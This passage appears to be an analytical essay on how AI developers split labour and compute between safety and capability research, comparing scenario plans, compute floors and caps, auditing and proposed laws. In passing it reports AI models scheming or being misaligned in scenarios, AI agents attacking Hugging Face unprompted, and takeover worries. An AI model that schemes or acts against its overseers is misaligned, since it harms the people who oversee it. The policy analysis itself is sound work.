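The table combines this with Redwood Research's rough formula, in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55. Compute for experiments stays the same, and the leader gives safety all the AI labour it takes from capability research. The last two columns show the labour given to safety, measured in months of work by the whole capability workforce.

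| Leader's pace relative to its rival | How long a 2-month lead lasts | How long a 9-month lead lasts | Capability labour moved to safety | Labour gained from a 2-month lead | Labour gained from a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 2 months | 9 months | 100% | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Half | 4 months | 18 months | 72% | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 80% | 10 months | 45 months | 33% | 3.3 | 15.0 |

Using up a lead gradually, by slowing capabilities work rather than stopping it, gives safety more labour as well as more calendar time, because moving a third of the labour to safety slows capabilities by only a fifth. A complete stop, however, frees the chips used for experiments and training, and no stronger model arrives while people are still studying the current one. A developer that suspects its best model of scheming, as OpenBrain does, should probably stop completely.

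Using even a short lead for safety research can add much more safety labour than a small constant share provides. Over the nine months of the race ending, 3 percent of a workforce of constant size adds up to 0.27 months of the whole workforce's labour. Moving the other 97 percent to safety for two months would add 1.94 months, about seven times as much. To get the same total without this shift, OpenBrain would have to give safety about 25 percent of its AI labour for all nine months. OpenBrain also has a lead of that length in the race ending, but doesn't use it to make the shift.

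A company can also lose its lead before using it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. A rival may speed up as its own AIs improve, so a company that plans to pause for nine months might have to restart after five. The government can extend the lead by strengthening security or restraining competitors, which is why political will matters so much in Greenblatt's plans.

With only a few months available, a company following Plan C would aim for a rapid, possibly "janky" handoff to AIs. It would have to trust those AIs on less evidence than it would want.

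Under Plan D, the company barely supports safety work, and a small team does it with limited compute. The race ending of *AI 2027* is close to Plan D. The slowdown ending begins like Plan C, with a company using its own lead, and moves towards Plan B when the president gives the company its rivals' chips.

The level of political will affects what a safety team should work on. A team that expects Plan A can start research that takes years. A team that expects Plan D should favour measures that need few resources and that a reluctant company will accept, and use its few chips on whatever most reduces the risk from the next model. If the team misjudges the political will, it could put its labour into a project that needs five years more than the team has.

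### Ten years by agreement

*AI 2040* is a detailed version of the best-supported case. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes how the world resumes training after long negotiations, under a joint regime called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The countries also keep AI progress reversible, partly through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which puts both sides' chips at risk if the deal breaks down.

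AI development continues during the delay. 80,000 Hours describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and a United States where only 8 percent of people have paid work by the mid-2030s. According to Axios, several companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly. Each would still have to divide its AI labour, but under much less pressure.

Ten extra years would make a low safety share far less harmful. If a nine-month critical stage became ten years longer and safety kept 3 percent of a workforce of constant size, safety would receive about 14 times as much labour. A developer could match that within the original nine months by raising safety's share to 43 percent. But no safety share could make up for the lost time for work that must be done in sequence, since nine months has room for only four successive two-month training runs, compared with 64 in the longer stage.

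Transparency could also raise the safety share indirectly. Once a company has to publish its algorithms, it gains less advantage from discovering a better one, so it has less reason to put nearly all its AI labour into capabilities. Outside safety researchers can also study its models, and their work doesn't depend on how the company divides its own compute.

Outsiders could also check the division more easily. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just coordinated a public assessment of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, argues that transparency would make alignment rules much simpler to write and enforce. Evaluators such as METR currently have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public.

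*AI 2040* relies less on a single breakthrough than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does, because its researchers have years to find methods that work and can discard several that don't. The scenario still assumes that alignment can be solved in about a decade and that AIs can safely do more and more of the work. It also assumes that an agreement will last ten years, a political assumption at least as large as the technical one in *AI 2027*.

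### Objections to the treaty scenario

Several readers think the extra years could disappear. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if researchers can publish freely, somebody will probably find an algorithm for building superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controls on giant data centres would then do little. The commenter would restrict the sharing of advanced AI research, as the United States once did with radar, and thinks the resulting slowdown would be most of the benefit.

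Others replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress depends on large amounts of compute. One of them estimated that about 90 percent of it does. If so, limits on data centres would also slow the development of new algorithms.

One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter rules but worried that they would leave the public less able to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that secrecy could undermine the treaty, because if only the US and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run superintelligent AI without the other finding out.

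This dispute matters for AI labour because a treaty based on data centres assumes that whoever controls the chips controls the number of AI researchers. That assumption would fail if a new algorithm could run a thousand times as many copies on the same hardware. A hidden cluster too small to matter in 2030 could then run a serious capabilities programme that devotes no labour to safety.

The discussion also produced a variant of the plan, "Plan A*", which would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips. Its proponent thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Safety research would have fewer AI researchers than in *AI 2040* but much more time to use them. That is a good trade if the hardest alignment work is serial or theoretical, but not if it needs large experiments.

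*AI 2040* includes a more drastic option, a shutdown called Plan S. One supporter hopes the shutdown would last more than 25 years, and an author concedes that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

One reader of AI Futures Project's post objects to the scenario's politics. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. The reader doubts that politicians think this way. The reader also expects that a government frightened enough to sign a treaty with China would take over the AI companies, and that such a treaty would be hard to combine with private ownership.

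A government takeover would change who decides how much AI labour goes to safety, but it wouldn't necessarily increase that amount. A government might give alignment far more labour than shareholders would allow, or it might treat the AI workforce as a military asset. In *AI 2027*, government officials sit on the oversight committee in both endings, yet in one of them the committee still votes to continue rather than slow down.

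In *Plan A*'s suggestions for further work, AI Futures Project says that it still has "tons of uncertainty" and asks for more research on whether the plan is feasible and desirable.

### How the authors have changed their assumptions

*AI 2027* has been reasonably accurate about the early speedup from AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI can double the pace of algorithmic progress shortly before January 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of all AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 implies a speedup of about 1.6 times.

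The next steps in the scenario look early. AI automates coding in March 2027, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts now put this more than a year later. Superintelligence follows nine months after that, which is also on the fast side of Lifland's current forecast. Steve Newman finds the scenario's highest speedups hard to believe. If he is right, the critical stage would last longer and a company would have more chances to notice a model like Agent-4.

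AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain a lead of only one month over two strong American competitors, because several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026. In the original scenario, OpenBrain used up a two-month lead on its detour through Safer-1. The same detour would now leave it about a month behind. The newer scenario also changes the assumption that OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 after learning that it is misaligned.

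Kokotajlo's view of how long alignment takes seems to me the most important difference. In *AI 2027*, a few hundred thousand AIs and several hundred people go from a misaligned model to an aligned one in about two months. By 2026, Kokotajlo thought even a billion aligned AIs would probably need more than a year to align superintelligence. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the slowdown ending was never a forecast of what would work and Safer-2 is not yet superintelligent. But anyone who accepts the later estimate should expect OpenBrain's four extra months to be too few, whatever share of its AI labour goes to safety.

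## Rules that would fix the split

Developers currently decide for themselves how much compute safety research gets. A developer that slows down alone mostly improves its rivals' chances of winning, so several proposals from the second half of 2026 would bind all the leading American developers at once. Some would set fixed shares of compute. Others would limit which models may do AI research, or set no split until a particular danger appears.

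### Floors for customers and safety

AI Futures Project proposed in August that the US government require each frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, and to publish the results of that research. A developer could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research, including training runs, experiments and AI researchers. If Anthropic gives safety about 4 percent of its total compute, as its July 2026 figure suggests, the 25 percent minimum would require roughly six times as much.

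Most of the slowdown comes from the customer floor. If the government raised it to 100 percent, developers would have no compute left for training, and the rule would amount to a pause. But a developer could get around the floor by having a customer generate training data with the developer's models and then buying that data, or by training on customers' conversations. AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree to do neither. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that work labelled as serving customers actually served them, though the group thinks harsh penalties and protected whistleblowers might be enough without auditors.

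The group would start the safety floor at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if developers managed to use all of it for capabilities. The government would raise it once the rules were producing safety research without much capability progress. It would also measure the capabilities of companies' unreleased models and adjust both floors if progress was faster than intended.

In Gan's equations, floors that started with the Automated Coder would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 28, even with spillover from safety research. The group concedes that constant shares add most of that time while AI is still relatively weak.

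### A cap on capability research

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed limiting capability research directly. Developers would publish audited figures on their compute use, then hold capability research to a fixed share of the total. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable measure, such as *AI 2040*'s Plan A or a shutdown.

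A simple calculation shows why the answer is about a year. If total compute keeps doubling, a capped developer eventually has as much compute for capability research as it would have had without the cap, only later. In equations like Gan's, the delay to any milestone is at most

doubling time of compute × log₂(old share / new share).

In Larsen and Dean's example, the developer initially uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. If compute doubles every six months, cutting that share to 15 percent delays a distant milestone by up to 12.6 months and a milestone 18 months away by about nine months.

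By the same formula, each further halving of the cap adds at most another six months of delay, so a ten-year delay would take about 20 halvings and leave capability research with roughly a millionth of its original share. A delay that long would also require limits on the total number of chips or on how developers use them.

A cap leaves open where the freed compute should go. Larsen and Dean illustrate one possible result with a looser cap of 20 percent, which also covers the small part of customer compute whose output the developer trains on.

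| Share of all compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research's share falls by 45 percentage points, and only about seven of those go to safety research. The developer could have given safety none of them and still complied with the cap.

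A floor on safety alone has the opposite weakness. A developer might give 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. It could meet a 25 percent safety floor by taking 20 points from customers. Safety research would then have five times as much compute, but capabilities would advance as fast as before. Under a 15 percent cap on capability research, the same developer could leave safety at 5 percent and give customers 80 percent. Capabilities would advance more slowly, which would give safety researchers more time but no additional compute.

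The August proposal avoids both problems because its two floors together act as a 5 percent cap. A government that preferred the November plan could get a similar effect by adding a safety floor.

### When one experiment does both

Any rule that fixes the split between safety and capabilities research needs a way to classify experiments that contribute to both. For example, when a developer trains a coding agent to stop cheating on its tests, safety researchers learn how to remove a kind of deception, and customers get an agent that completes more of its tasks properly. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a similar mixture, and the developer will always know more about its experiments than the regulator does.

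Larsen and Dean would count the experiment as capability research because their definition covers any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This makes it harder for a developer to pass off capability research as safety work. But the coding experiment would then compete with training runs for the same 15 percent. The developer would have a reason to drop it, or to prefer safety work that doesn't improve its products, even though some of the most useful alignment work probably does.

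In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier discuss this danger for rules that apply above a certain cost or amount of compute. They argue that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes, and that a good standard should reduce gaming without discouraging developers from managing risks responsibly. These two aims conflict here because a broad definition of capability research closes loopholes but also penalises some real safety work.

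If the rule used a narrow definition and excluded only work aimed at higher scores on ordinary benchmarks, a developer could still count an interpretability tool as safety work even if it mostly helped capability researchers. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as developers cannot gain much capability from compute labelled as something else.

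### Publishing instead of classifying

AI Futures Project's main proposal is to let developers count almost any research as safety research, provided they publish it. A developer that used its safety compute to find a better training method would supply all the compute itself and then have to share the method with every competitor. It would do better to count that experiment against its capability budget, so regulators would not have to judge whether each project was safety research.

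Full publication would make some safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments often use a developer's latest model and production code, which the developer will not want to reveal. If it had to publish everything, the developer might use an older model or simplified code instead, and the results might not apply to its latest systems. AI Futures Project would therefore let developers withhold some code approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that developers still disclosed any capability progress.

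Publication also spreads whatever capability progress safety research produces. Suppose three developers of equal size each give 25 percent of their compute to safety, and the capability spillover from each one's safety research is worth 5 percent of its compute. If they publish everything and none of their findings overlap, each gains the equivalent of 15 percent. In Gan's equations, takeoff would then last about 24 months instead of 28. Real findings would overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but developers in China could read them too. In return, each developer would get the others' safety findings, which could easily be worth a few months.

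The alternative that AI Futures Project considers competitive would keep the research private. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability insights from that research in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the floor. For example, if it wanted capability research to have the equivalent of 10 percent of compute and the auditors found that safety research contributed 7.5 percent, the developer could spend only 2.5 percent on capability research directly.

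Auditing would protect secrets and let researchers use the best models, but the auditors would have to estimate the value of an idea that nobody has yet tried at full scale. Publication seems better for general methods, and auditing for work that depends on a developer's latest model.

### Checking the figures

All of these rules depend on knowing what a developer's chips are doing. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, each developer records how many chip-hours every job uses, who started it and which code and data it involves. If an AI agent launches a job, the record identifies the agent. The developer converts hours on different chips to a common unit, and AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. The developer might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would verify them.

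Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer says do not advance capabilities. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be selected. If a tenth of the compute used by these projects went to capability research, a sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one capability project. If the fraction were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent, though repeated samples would probably include one within a few months. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the developer's description.

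Developers could also do the forbidden work on chips that are not in the records, for instance by having an outside company run it. Lifland argues that this threatens nearly every rule for slowing AI, including ones that don't involve compute shares. A ban on unsafe training runs, for example, does little if a developer can carry one out in a data centre that auditors don't know about.

Larsen and Dean think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if developers tried hard to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a developer under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent, which would make capability research about 18 percent faster in Gan's equations. The same error would more than double the 5 percent that the August proposal leaves for capability research. Larsen and Dean also want the disclosures to carry legal liability, so that chief executives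 and boards would have a reason to check the numbers themselves.

### Reallocation after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a US science and technology policy think tank, would rather the government prepare for a reallocation than order one now. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If developers passed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff away from that research. They could instead serve customers, build new applications, make models safer, or protect society against what models can do.

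The plan's example thresholds include an unusually fast rise in capabilities, an AI that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and misalignment incidents that cause more than a certain amount of harm. Fist and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, and want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing AI, to draft guidelines that set the real thresholds and an appropriate split between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. Even then, crossing a threshold would only trigger consideration of a reallocation.

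People can support this approach without agreeing on how fast AI will advance. Those who expect AI research to stay slow can accept a rule for fast progress because they don't think it will ever apply, while those who expect an explosion get a plan before it starts. Companies also give up nothing while the danger remains hypothetical.

The plan has a serious timing problem, however. If the threshold depends on harm from misaligned AI, the government learns that it needs more safety research only after an incident, and the worst incidents might leave no chance to respond. A threshold based on the speed of progress would give earlier warning, but in a nine-month takeoff, even three months of deliberation would take a third of the time.

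Fist and colleagues also suggest the centre could subsidise compute for developers' alignment teams. This would increase safety research without taking chips from anyone, but it would be expensive. They recommend an annual budget of at least $84 million for the whole centre, and Anthropic alone spent more than 100 times that on compute in the first half of 2026.

### Amodei's essays

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow capability progress without setting how developers divide their compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worries that a similar group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

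The essay proposes three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

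Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or autonomous action. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so another year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time is valuable only if developers use it for safety research, yet none of the plan's three steps covers how much compute that research should get.

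*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to independent testing and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without human intervention, and the government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

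The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a rule like this might work. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and use the model only for safety testing until the period ended. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, because a ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

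A waiting period could change how much safety researchers achieve with their share of compute, though it does not change the share itself. If the rule exempted safety research, as AI Futures Project would ideally do in its own version, safety teams could use each new model months before capability teams, which would raise the speedup ratio. But developers would then rely for safety research on the models they had tested least.

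### Lifland's reply

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published a day after the November essay, Lifland (2026) welcomed the requirements for risk assessments, testing and evaluators but argued that the rest was too weak. The table shows the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how long each measure would delay AI. Anthropic has said it will try the 14-day wait as an experiment. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

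| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland also estimates that postponing one large pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although this is probably a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because research continues while the run waits, and the run can then use every improvement researchers have found in the meantime. Rules that delay only training therefore let unused ideas accumulate. These ideas could cause a sudden jump in capabilities later, or rivals could steal them.

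A 15 percent cap would delay AI several times as long as the 60–90 day waiting period, and would also slow the discovery of those ideas. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap's immediate slowdown with the more lasting effects of keeping new models out of AI research.

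The dispute over rules stems from a disagreement about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead over China allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed. If Lifland is right, a domestic rule about compute shares could gain time for a treaty but could not provide the years that alignment needs.

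### The White House Accord

The US government's own arrangement with developers relies on voluntary commitments and is much looser than any of these plans. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September.

Companies that follow the Accord maintain four layers of protection for frontier models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the Accord allows for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

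The Accord sets no minimum share of compute for safety and no maximum for capability research. A developer could comply while giving safety 1 percent of its compute, as long as its controls satisfied its board and auditors. The audits could still help with a later rule, because auditors working inside the companies could learn to check compute records before any law depended on such checks.

### Could China overtake?

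If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most capable AI might come from companies outside the rules. AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers would no longer have new American models and algorithms to learn from. The United States could also speed up again if China came close.

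Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China gave capability research 64 percent of its compute, like Larsen and Dean's uncapped developer, the United States could cut its own share to about 7 percent and still match China's capability compute. A 15 percent cap would give it about twice as much as China, while the 5 percent in the August proposal would give it somewhat less.

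This comparison treats each country as one developer. If China pooled all its compute in one project and three American companies each had a third of American compute, a 15 percent cap would leave each company with about 70 percent as much capability compute as the Chinese project. Parrack considers this possibility, along with the chance that export controls fail. A 15 percent cap therefore looks tolerable if American companies can share research or if China's developers also compete with each other, but a much lower cap would be risky without an agreement.

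### What customers would lose

Fist and colleagues warn that slower AI progress could delay economic growth and new cures. But the AI Futures Project's rules would give customers more compute, so the loss would come from waiting for better models. In Gan's equations, raising customers' share of compute from 45 to 70 percent makes their services about 25 percent more valuable at the start of takeoff. For about a year, customers stay better off than they would have been under full-speed development. By month 18, when full-speed development would have produced top-expert-dominating AI, their services are worth about half what they would have been at full speed.

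Customers would instead have less capacity if developers met a safety floor by taking compute from them. The Institute for Progress would also want any plan to keep AI companies commercially viable, which could be difficult if a rule freed a lot of compute for customers at once and prices fell.

### Meeting the quota without reducing risk

A developer can meet a requirement to use at least 25 percent of its compute on safety research without making anyone safer. Suppose its safety researchers can make good use of only 10 percent. They have to find a use for the other 15 percent, and the easiest option is to run the same tests on more models more often. A company that wants to keep its best people on capabilities will also prefer safety projects that need many chips and little thought. Theoretical alignment research needs few chips, so a developer could do none of it and still comply.

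Choosing a slightly wrong percentage is a smaller problem. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by having to commit to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. Poor safety research is a much bigger problem, because giving it far more compute barely lowers the risk.

Publication would at least let outsiders see when the work was worthless, and donations to nonprofits would give some of the compute to people who want to use it well. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI in the near future and worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a better one. A small safety floor is one mechanism governments could test before then. AI Futures Project recommends trying a floor of 5 to 20 percent, partly to find out which publication rules work.

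A limit on risk itself would give developers no credit for useless research. In August, AI Futures Project considered this the ideal rule if governments could implement it well. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company. The government might then require the company to keep that risk below, for example, 1 percent a month, and the company could choose the cheapest way to comply. But nobody knows how to measure this risk, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates. By December, Lifland preferred compute caps for the time being. Monthly risk limits would also give developers little reason to fund alignment research that might take years to produce results, so a government that adopted them might still want to keep a safety floor.
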